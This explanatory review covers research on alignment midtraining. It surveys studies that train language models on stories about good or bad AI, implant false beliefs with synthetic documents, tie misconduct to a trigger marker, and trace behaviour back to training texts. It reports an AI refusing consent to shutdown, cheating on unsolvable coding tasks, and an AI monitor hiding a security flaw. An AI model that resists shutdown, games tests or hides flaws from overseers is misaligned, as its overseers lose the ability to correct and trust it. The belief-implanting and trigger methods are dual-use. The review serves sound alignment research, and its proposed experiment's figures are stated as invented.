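OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect in a model similar to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AI. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

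One of the documents about good AI is the synopsis of a film called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI monitor named Astra checks code written by another AI and chooses honesty over deception. One of the documents about bad AI is a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and does not report it.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good examples chose the good option most often and the copy trained on bad examples least often, as expected. The differences among the three copies were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three chose the good option much more often than the small models had.

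The expected order no longer held on most of the seven chat tests, which covered topics such as deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. The copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on five tests. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained on neither.

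The researchers also gave the models autonomous tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. If a model had absorbed the moral of "The Watcher Within", it should have cheated less than one trained on stories about a monitor that keeps quiet. Either the models learned something closer to "an AI monitor reports security flaws", or they learned a broader lesson that was lost during the training on mathematics and code.

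The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both found near transfer, and Tice and colleagues did not test how models act when working on their own, because their models were too small for such tasks. OpenAI's result conflicts more with Anthropic's, since Anthropic's documents and stories did reduce misconduct in such tests.

### Possible reasons for the weaker results

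OpenAI suggests that the documents' effect might have lasted better if the model had seen them earlier. Results from the small models give this little support. After chat training, models that had seen the good examples only at the end chose the bad option 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those that had seen them throughout. However, Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which might weaken the effect of late examples more quickly.

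The amount of data doesn't look like the main problem either. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of training almost eliminated bad choices in the small models, and OpenAI used about two-thirds as many tokens. A larger model might need more, but nobody has tested this with these documents.

Model size seems to matter in a related experiment, but the results didn't steadily improve or worsen with size. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), a team that included members of both research groups, describe the experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents in which AI systems behave badly only when a special marker appears in their instructions. They then taught the model to give risky advice with the marker present. Without the marker, it later gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for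 a model that hadn't trained on the documents. Even documents about other kinds of misconduct, such as an AI resisting its developers, reduced the risky advice. But the method did not work reliably with models from the same family that had 30 billion and 550 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings.

None of this explains why bad examples sometimes helped. OpenAI hypothesizes that any documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient, which makes good behavior easier to learn afterwards. This is plausible because even the documents about bad AI explain what the other choice would have been. The small models that saw bad examples throughout training also ended up better after chat training than those with no added documents (26.8% compared with 41.0%). But the models that saw bad examples only at the end of training, which is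 closer to when OpenAI added its documents, stayed worse, at 47.5%.

The models may also have become better at recognizing tests after training on thousands of accounts of AI systems facing temptation. Both good and bad examples could have this effect, so it would produce much the same scores as greater salience. OpenAI mentions the possibility but did not control for it. Its models reasoned in writing before they answered, so researchers could check whether those trained on the documents more often mentioned being tested.

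Another possibility is that these were the wrong kind of documents. They mostly show what an AI did in a specific high-stakes dilemma, whereas many of Anthropic's stories show a character in ordinary conversations, and its other documents explain the constitution's principles. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds in the same model. Documents may not even be necessary. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) reported that chat fine-tuning gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash good traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

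Critics have also worried that a model might recognize such documents as fabricated. One reply, in the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, is that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's reliability makes little difference, which suggests that disclosure wouldn't weaken the stories' effect much, at least in current models.

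### A charter that models quoted but didn't follow

The best evidence on the role of later training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used documents about an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter that favors the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Others described clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

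The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a more expensive crew, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheese preferences in Li and colleagues' experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples.

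This changed when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The model trained on the charter then followed it only 13% of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The size of the drop is less surprising given that every other assignment fit both motives. Only those 164 distinguished between the motives, and they all contradicted the documents. Still, a developer's training data could easily contain a few such contradictions. For example, a model might learn honesty from the miller fable and then be trained on a small number of sample conversations in which the Assistant keeps quiet about a billing error.

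The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Jose and Stastny found a similar gap when their model defended a view about reward hacking that didn't affect its conduct as expected. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments and let it reason first. The model sometimes quoted, word for word, phrases from the charter that it had seen only in the documents, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This is the reverse of the hypothesis about stories, because the model kept some of the wording but didn't act on the lesson.

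The documents also had less influence after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, the smaller model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than one that hadn't trained on the charter documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Reinforcement learning could well be one reason OpenAI's results were weak, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior.

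Baines and colleagues tested transfer more directly by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about the whole charter raised the large model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. In a model with 27 billion weights, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them. This partly supports teaching through stories, which show rules being applied. It also suggests that the models learned individual rules more than a general commitment to the charter.

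### Concern for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) dealt with animal welfare, which chatbots' usual safety training largely ignores, so the effect of new documents was easier to see. A language model wrote roughly 2,500 memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts. In these texts, helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy for nonhuman beings, and considering animals' welfare leads to better results. In one memo, a Singapore park reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. The texts weren't stories with a moral, and they never told the reader to care about animals.

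The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of sample conversations in which the Assistant shows concern for animals. They then asked 26 questions about new situations. In one, a farmer wants help scheduling pesticide spraying on 1,200 acres of corn and doesn't mention wildlife. In another, a biologist wonders whether to remove an invented sea creature from its home. A language model judged the answers by up to 13 criteria, such as whether they offered less harmful alternatives. To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers trained both copies further on conversations unrelated to animals.

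| First training | Score right afterwards | After 2,500 unrelated conversations | After 5,000 unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents about animals** | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| **Conversations about animals** | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents learned from about 5.1 million tokens on the subject, and the copy trained on conversations from only 0.2 million, so the large initial difference between them doesn't show that documents teach values better than conversations do.

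Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that the documents' advantage disappears after 5,000 unrelated conversations. Most of the loss came in the first 2,500. After that, the score of the copy trained on the documents rose slightly, and the gap closed because the other copy's score rose more. The other copy had also been trained on concern for animals, so an equal score doesn't mean that the documents no longer had an effect.

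A different comparison in the same paper suggests that some of the effect did last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another model on similarly produced documents about dense cities. After further training on about 5,000 unrelated conversations, it scored 44.8%, while a model that had trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%. This is weaker durability than the title of their online post, *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*, implies. Training on 5,000 conversations is also a much easier test than the 2.15 million that Tice and colleagues used. The effect of their good examples survived that test, perhaps because they added the examples before the model had any chat training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model that was already an assistant.

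Further training might undo the effects of even a long round of chat training. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that models drifted back toward their pretrained behavior when fine-tuned on harmless material such as programming problems. The researchers withdrew the claim, saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", after a test with far more data in which the models kept roughly the tendencies they had after chat training.

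Training on the animal documents also seems to have had a broader effect than teaching concern for animals. The model trained on these documents gave more compassionate answers about people, such as a homeless man outside an office, than the model trained on city documents, and this difference remained after further training. But the benchmark had only five questions about compassion for people, and many of the answers were incoherent. The animal documents made no significant difference on separate tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to harmful requests.

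## What a model can say about where it learned something

The hypothesis's third claim is that a model invents plausible episodes when asked which stories it learned from. Suppose a model trained on the miller fable now points out billing errors, and a user asks where it learned to do that. To answer correctly, the model would have to identify this habit in itself, correctly classify the miller as real or fictional, and recall the fable. A model could have one of these abilities without the others.

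### Describing a habit

Models can sometimes describe a habit they learned in training. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 with fine-tuned models that had never trained on descriptions of their own behavior. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest addition fine-tuning can make to a model's weights, was enough to produce this ability. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal state, could reproduce the effect. One vector can hardly hold a record of the training examples, so a model can probably describe a habit without remembering where it came from.

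*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) provides similar evidence. It presents a method for getting fine-tuned models to report what they learned, and applies it to three cases in which narrow training had made a model misbehave much more broadly. The reports mostly described the broad behavior instead of repeating the training data. Some reports were false, though only about half as many as with an earlier method.

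In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions as 100 different characters and compared the preferences the models reported with those their decisions revealed. Late in training, a model with 32 billion weights improved only modestly on the decisions, to a score of 0.92, but its score for faithful reporting rose sharply, to 0.83, although the training never involved self-reports. However, all except the smallest models did better than chance before any such training. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the decisions and the reports, in which case the two can agree without any self-knowledge.

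*Strangers to Themselves* gives more reason for doubt. When models had only a description of a situation, the correlation between their predicted and actual behavior was 0.04. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did. Models' estimates of harmful behavior were also, on average, 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a capable AI in general.

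These results are compatible. The fine-tuning experiments trained models to have particular habits, while *Strangers to Themselves* examined tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained. A model can't work out from a general idea of how AI behaves that its developers have just added a strange habit. But it can claim to be honest from that general idea alone, because most chatbots describe themselves as honest. If a model trained on the miller fable reports that it would mention a billing error, that is weak evidence that it learned anything from the fable. A report that it tends to bring up crows would be much better evidence.

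### Documents marked as false

Readers of a novel know that it is fiction, and a model might in principle use the same knowledge to limit what it learns from a story. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this with false factual claims. To implant a claim, they usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. In some versions, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts.

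The notices weakened belief only in blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The models could read the notices. When the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether to trust them, the models easily recognized that the documents were false, but training on the same text still changed what they believed.

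The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, even without a notice. The trained models rated the documents about their implanted claims as more realistic than the original model did and, for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues found one method that did prevent belief. They replaced the documents with sample chats, each of which began with a statement that the claims were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. Once they removed this opening, the model no longer expressed the false belief. The same idea worked only partly with documents. They suggest that pretending confines the effect of training to a role, so the model's normal character doesn't change.

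*Story Imprinting* gives evidence that this doesn't protect the Assistant from everything it reads in fiction. In the paper's training examples, a user had plainly asked for fiction, yet the Assistant adopted the characters' habits. Perhaps the effect stays within a role only when the model plays the character itself, rather than just writing about one. Habits may also differ from factual beliefs in this respect.

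The way a text presents a falsehood can also affect how a model trained on it behaves. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) took 12 facts for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome and trained it on a false one. Some of the training text only instructed the model to answer according to the false outcome. Other text described a world in which that outcome and its consequences had happened, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The two versions led to different degrees of misaligned behavior.

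Appel and Richter proposed that fiction's influence on readers grows over time because readers forget where a claim came from. Forgetting isn't needed to explain Slocum and colleagues' result, because the notice marking a document as false was in the model's context each time it trained on that document. The result also doesn't show whether a trained model can do source monitoring in the usual sense, which would mean later saying, without seeing the documents, that it had learned the claim from a text marked as false.

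A network may retain some trace of whether a source was true or false. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using the model's internal states. The classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. One classifier relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios. It also relied on how normal a text seemed, so it may have been detecting the odd style of the synthetic documents.

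### Recalling a particular text

No published study appears to have asked a model to retell the stories that shaped its behavior and then checked its answers against the training texts. The closest experiments test whether models can name a topic, put passages in order or recognize wording.

Slocum and colleagues told their fine-tuned models that they had recently trained on some false information, and asked what it might be. One model listed general areas where it could be wrong and gave the example of an advisory committee's recommendation on the drug Relyvrio, the subject of its implanted claim. But models named the implanted subject about as often when the researchers told them the information was true. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made the subject more prominent in the models' processing, so it came up easily.

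The researchers mixed in ordinary web pages and started each document with a tag that they left out of the loss calculation. The models could then hardly ever name the subject when asked once, but they still believed the claim. This is the best evidence so far that a model can keep what it learned from a set of documents without being able to say what the documents were about. However, the experiment concerned facts rather than values, and a second model could often help the first identify the subject over a four-turn conversation.

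Slocum and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning had shifted a small model's internal states, then pushed those states further in the same direction. The model then wrote text that resembled the training documents in style and content. This method might help recover stories a model can't recall on request. But the researchers measured only overall similarity, so their results don't show whether the details in these texts were remembered or made up.

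Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, tested memory for the order of passages in a book. They showed models two passages of 20 or 50 words and asked which came first, so guessing would be right half the time. When models were also given a 250-word excerpt containing both passages, they were right up to 95% of the time. Fine-tuning models on the books did not significantly improve their accuracy when they were tested without an excerpt. People who had finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* about a week earlier scored up to 70%.

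Pink and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a model's weights support memory for facts but not for episodes. They split the books into 5,000-word pieces for training, so the models never saw passages from different pieces together. A model could also remember that the miller walked through the rain without remembering whether he shut the mill before or after.

Recognizing the right wording may be easier. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave models a passage from a book along with three paraphrases and asked which was the original. Because models tend to favor certain positions, the researchers tried all 24 orders of the four options. They compared the scores with those for books published too recently to be in the training data. ChatGPT picked the original for nearly 80% of the passages from *The Hobbit*, where guessing would give 25%. People found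 the task difficult whether the book was old or new.

This tests what is stored in the model's weights, since nothing in the prompt reveals which version is the original. But all four options mean the same thing, so it measures memory for wording. A test of memory for the episode would need wrong options that change what happened.

Even a perfect recitation doesn't show where a model learned a text. Microsoft's Phi-4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *Beloved* from it. They found that all these passages appeared several times on websites such as Goodreads. A model that recited the miller fable might likewise have learned it from a review of a story collection.

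Developers could try to train a model to link what it learns to the source. The method in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every pretraining document an identifier, then uses some of the documents to train the model to cite the right identifier with its answers. The researchers test it on documents left out of the citation training. Without something like this, a model has no label to look up when a user asks for its source, so it has to produce an answer some other way.

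### False-memory tests in context

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, also tested language models with word lists that produce false memories in people. They showed six models 12 lists, then asked about 168 words, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of new words that each model correctly judged to be new. For these lists, people correctly reject only about 30% of the lures, which are words closely related to a list but not on it.

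| Model | Unrelated new words | Lures |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 100% | 79.8% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 100% | 93.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 100% | 98.9% |
| **Qwen2 7B** | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| **Qwen2 72B** | 100% | 100% |

The larger models rejected almost every lure. Gemma 2 9B accepted about a fifth of the lures but no unrelated words, a weak version of the human error. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all new words, so its mistakes did not depend on meaning.

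In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of lures and 5.3% of other new words. Two small open models rejected every lure. People accept lures about six times as often as GPT-4.1 did, though the paper describes the model's errors as highly consistent with the human effect.

Overlapping material caused far more errors. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a long list that paired invented objects with invented locations, then tested it on new combinations of the same items. The model wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new combinations when each item had appeared in one pair, and 52.5% when each had appeared in 20, though even then it recognized nearly all the true pairs. A collection of fables in which many millers, widows and bakers return many coins and rings might cause similar errors.

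Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested source monitoring in six models. The user either supplied both words of a pair or gave only the first and let the model choose the second. The model then had to identify who had supplied the second word. When the question came in the same short exchange, the models correctly identified all of their own words. When it came after a block of pairs, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's.

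That gap partly reflects a bias toward attributing words to the user. In the runs without feedback, the models correctly attributed 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's. The average of the two is 57.4%, not much better than guessing.

All of these experiments test memory of the context. The list or conversation is still in the text the model is processing, so the model can consult it, whereas a person has to rely on memory. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve math problems before some of the tests, but the list stayed in the context, and the model recognized every studied word with or without this delay. Ranjan and colleagues' results show that models can fail to use information in their context, which is a different problem from losing it after training.

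In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and 50 people ten memory tasks, including retelling a short story. The models scored close to the maximum. All of them could repeat 20 digits, for example, while people averaged 6.88. The researchers then made the models write no more than four notes and answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became more like people's, although the models didn't always forget the same things people did.

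The notes were still in the context, so even this doesn't test memory in the weights. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests models on the order of passages but deliberately studies memory of the context, so it puts the whole book in the prompt. Testing the hypothesis about stories would require training a model on the word lists and then asking about them with no list in the prompt, which none of these studies did.

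### A proposed experiment on all three claims

The experiment below is an original proposal that nobody has run, and all its numbers are made up. It would test all three claims on the same stories in the same models.

Researchers would write 2,000 fables in which someone corrects a mistake that had benefited them, without stating the moral. Each fable would have a control version with the same people and details but no mistake to correct. In the control version of the miller's story, the miller would count the coins correctly and walk through the rain to visit the widow for some other reason.

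They would split the fables into two random halves and train four copies of a base model. Two "lesson" models would each train on one half of the fables, and two control models on the matching control versions. Each copy would see every fable in its half once, mixed into a large amount of ordinary text, and then get the same small amount of chat training. Every fable would therefore be familiar to one lesson model and new to the other. This comparison is essential because Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models improved almost as much on events they had never read about as on events they had.

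The researchers would then run four tests, with no fables in the context:

- **Conduct.** The models face 400 held-out dilemmas, such as the supplier's invoice or a bug in their own code that nobody has noticed.
- **Wording.** The models get the first sentence of a fable, and the researchers check whether they continue it word for word.
- **Episode.** The researchers compare the probabilities of true sentences and lures, allowing for any gap that existed before training.
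- **Source.** The researchers ask 500 times, in varied words, for a story from training that taught the model to correct such mistakes. The model may answer that it doesn't remember.

An answer to the last question would count as recall if it contained at least three of five arbitrary details the researchers had picked beforehand from one fable. They would apply the same rule to the fables the model had not seen, to measure how often an invented story matches by chance. They would also exclude answers that mixed several studied fables or retold older stories, such as the legend of the young Abraham Lincoln walking miles to return a few cents. Identifying the older stories requires a model whose training data is public.

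Suppose a lesson model behaves well in 64% of the dilemmas and a control model in 41%. The standard error of this 23-point difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of dilemmas. The researchers would still need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can differ.

Suppose also that the lesson model can continue only 1% of the fables word for word. It prefers the true sentence for 54% of the 1,000 fables it studied and for 52% of the 1,000 it didn't. This difference is smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points, so there is no sign that the model remembers the episodes. The real advantage could still be as large as about six points, and testing more fables would give a more precise estimate.

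When the model is asked for 500 stories, 12 of its answers match a fable it studied and 11 match one it didn't, so the matches are probably luck. Another 18 mix studied fables, 49 retell older stories, and 70 are statements that it doesn't remember. The other 340 (68%) are inventions. Together, these results would support the whole hypothesis. The table compares them with other possible outcomes.

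| Outcome | Good conduct (control: 41%) | Continued word for word | True sentence preferred (studied / new fables) | Source answers that recall a studied fable | Source answers that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three claims hold** | 64% | 1% | 54% / 52% | 2% | 68% |
| **Wording is kept** | 64% | 70% | 97% / 52% | 75% | 8% |
| **Episodes are kept without the wording** | 64% | 1% | 88% / 52% | 60% | 15% |
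| **Episodes are stored but not recalled** | 64% | 1% | 75% / 52% | 2% | 68% |
| **No lesson is learned** | 42% | 1% | 54% / 52% | 2% | 68% |
| **The model admits it doesn't remember** | 64% | 1% | 54% / 52% | 2% | 8% |

A model that learned no lesson could invent just as many stories as one that fits the hypothesis, so the last column is weak evidence unless the first shows that the model learned the lesson. If the model preferred sentences true to the fables but couldn't retell the fables, it would have stored the episodes without being able to recall them. It would then be inventing stories in place of the ones it couldn't recall, and longer prompts or reasoning might help it recall the real ones.

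If the model answered that it didn't remember, the third claim would be false even though the other two held. This outcome would be hard to interpret in an ordinary chatbot, because chat training may have taught it to say that it can't recall specific training texts. That is one reason to start from a base model and keep the chat training short. The researchers should also ask the control models the same question. If those models describe stories that taught them a habit they don't have, their answers probably just reflect the question's premise.

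The experiment also needs a case in which recall should succeed. The researchers could train another copy on the same fables, repeated 100 times each. If that copy could continue the fables word for word but still invented stories when asked for its source, the question would be a poor cue for recall, and the same failure after one exposure would be weak evidence that verbatim memory was missing. They could also add the three instructions from conjoint recognition to estimate how much gist and verbatim memory each contribute.

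Another version could present half of the fables as news reports and half as fiction. The researchers would then ask the model whether the miller was a real person and compare its behavior after each kind of text. If Slocum and colleagues' results extend to values, the label should have little effect on the model's behavior, whether or not the model can remember it.

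## Tracing a value back to the stories that taught it

When a model can't identify the stories that shaped it, people have to look for them in its training data. Suppose a model points out billing errors, and an auditor with access to the model and all its training texts wants to know which texts caused this behavior. The auditor could search for matching words, search by meaning, estimate each text's influence, retrain the model without some of the texts, or ask the model. Most of these methods get harder if the model holds the value only as gist, because its behavior may share no words, characters or events with the stories behind it.

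### Matching words

A word search ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. A word search works well when the model has kept some of the wording. If the auditor gets the model to produce the phrase "four silver coins", a search for it should quickly lead to the miller fable.

The model's letter about the laptops makes a much worse query because it mentions a supplier and a bill, and the fable has neither. Searching for "honest" doesn't help either, since the fable never uses the word. For the spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers removed the stories that named a preference. A search for "hates spreadsheets" would probably have found nothing, even though the training set was full of hints that the helpers hated them.

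### Searching by meaning

A language model can also turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for similar lists could find a version of the miller fable about a blacksmith and a bag of nails. But an embedding also reflects a text's subject, and a letter about laptops may be closer to other business letters than to a story about flour. The search could then wrongly match texts by their events, as Narvaez and colleagues' third graders did. An auditor could instead have a language model read every text and flag those with a certain moral, but the auditor would need to know which moral to look for.

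In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving subtly harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. They found that such training strengthens certain "features", directions in the network's internal state that respond to recognizable themes. Artificially strengthening one of these features in the model Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most. Many described villains, or people dominating and controlling others.

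When the researchers fine-tuned models on a selection of these pages about villains, the models mostly became incoherent rather than villainous. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of that version's answers made little sense. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration raised the rate to 10.4%, compared with only 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages.

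The subject of the pages mattered mainly when the training text looked like a chat or came from a language model. The human-written pages might still have shaped the features during pretraining, when a model is trained on far more than a thousand of them. Vetter and colleagues couldn't test this, and had to use a public collection of web pages because the models' own training data is secret.

### Influence functions

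A search by meaning finds relevant texts, whether or not they affected the model. An influence function instead estimates how a model's output would change if one training text were given more or less weight. The formula comes from statistics:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, z is a training text, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on that text. The auditor chooses f, the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a reply that mentions the two unbilled laptops. The gradient, written ∇, lists how much a quantity would change if each weight increased slightly. Training on z pushes the weights in the direction −∇L, which makes the text more probable. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the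 data. The influence is therefore large if learning the text moves the weights in a direction that also makes the reply more likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇f = (2, 1) and ∇L = (−3, 1). The curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, and the weights don't interact. The influence is −(2 × −3 / 1 + 1 × 1 / 4) = 5.75. To estimate the effect of adding one more copy of the text, the auditor divides the influence by the number of training texts. With 1,000 texts, the log-probability of the reply rises by 0.00575, which makes the reply about 0.6% more likely.

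A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, but developers usually stop training before then.

### Hal and the man in the desert

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining texts that most increased the likelihood of this answer.

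For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little else to do with it. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. The second text, which involves neither AI nor shutdown, was about a man who is close to death in a desert, with a snake watching him, and wants to go on living.

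The desert story is what one would expect if a large model keeps the gist of stories and applies it elsewhere. Translation gave similar evidence, because an English text's influence on a conversation in another language can't come from shared English words. When the researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish, the most influential English texts had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

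But the top-ranked text was still about a computer, and a list of texts about survival is easy to interpret after the fact. The refusal also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers calculated influence in smaller models that had only been pretrained. They say their results show why the assistant could give such an answer at all, not why it gave that answer instead of another. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they may have missed more influential texts.

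No single text had much effect. An influence score of 1 makes a reply about 2.7 times as likely, and a score of 0.1 makes it about 11% more likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model. In five other examples, the influential text shown for the large model scored lower than the one shown for the small model (0.126 against 0.681 in one case). If larger models draw on more abstract similarities, they have more texts to draw on, and each text may matter less. A list of the top ten stories could then be accurate but explain very little of the value.

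Surprisingly, the method also had the weakness of assigning a text much influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. If the same is true of conduct, a fable that opens with the miller walking through the rain and explains the coin only later might get a low score, although a human reader would see the same moral in either order.

### Tests against retrained models

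Grosse and colleagues couldn't check their results by retraining a 52-billion-weight model without the Hal scene. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made such a check possible in *Under the Influence* by using small models. They found every sentence they could in the training data with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Influence functions should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions.

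For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property, compared with at most 30% for reflexives and 35% for facts. A word search did perfectly on reflexives because it only had to find words like "himself". Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still indirectly relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn the reflexive. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that this gap between influential texts and texts that state the fact narrows in larger models.

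An auditor tracing a value back to its source stories should expect the same mixture. If a model learned honesty partly from stories in which people simply count their change carefully, those stories would rank highly and look like errors.

Part of the problem is that a reply expresses more than the value. The letter to the supplier is also polite, about laptops and in English, and texts can rank highly for any of those reasons. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reply with a direction in the model's internal state that represents a trait, such as being evil. The formula stays almost the same, but f now measures how strongly the trait is active. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait more when this method ranked them than when ordinary influence functions did.

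They also tried a shortcut that skips the gradients and measures only how strongly each training text activates the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. At those speeds, scoring the three million fables in *TF1-EN-3M* would take two days instead of forty. The shortcut often worked about as well as influence functions on the fine-tuning data they tested. But it resembles Vetter and colleagues' search, which found pages that activated a feature strongly but didn't produce the behavior.

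Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the best evidence that influence scores can predict something as broad as a disposition. They trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it broadly misaligned, then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. They repeated the training 12 times for each choice of examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
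|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing the examples that a separate safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores contained information that rating each text by its content did not provide. The scores worked better for the model they came from than for other models. Different models may therefore learn the same value from different texts, and an audit of one model may not apply to another.

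These examples were chats in which the Assistant itself gave bad advice. Nobody appears to have run the same test on stories whose characters pass a trait to the Assistant.

### Retraining without a group of texts

Most of the misalignment remained even after Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth. They also found that a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as all of it. When many texts teach the same thing, a model can learn it without most of them.

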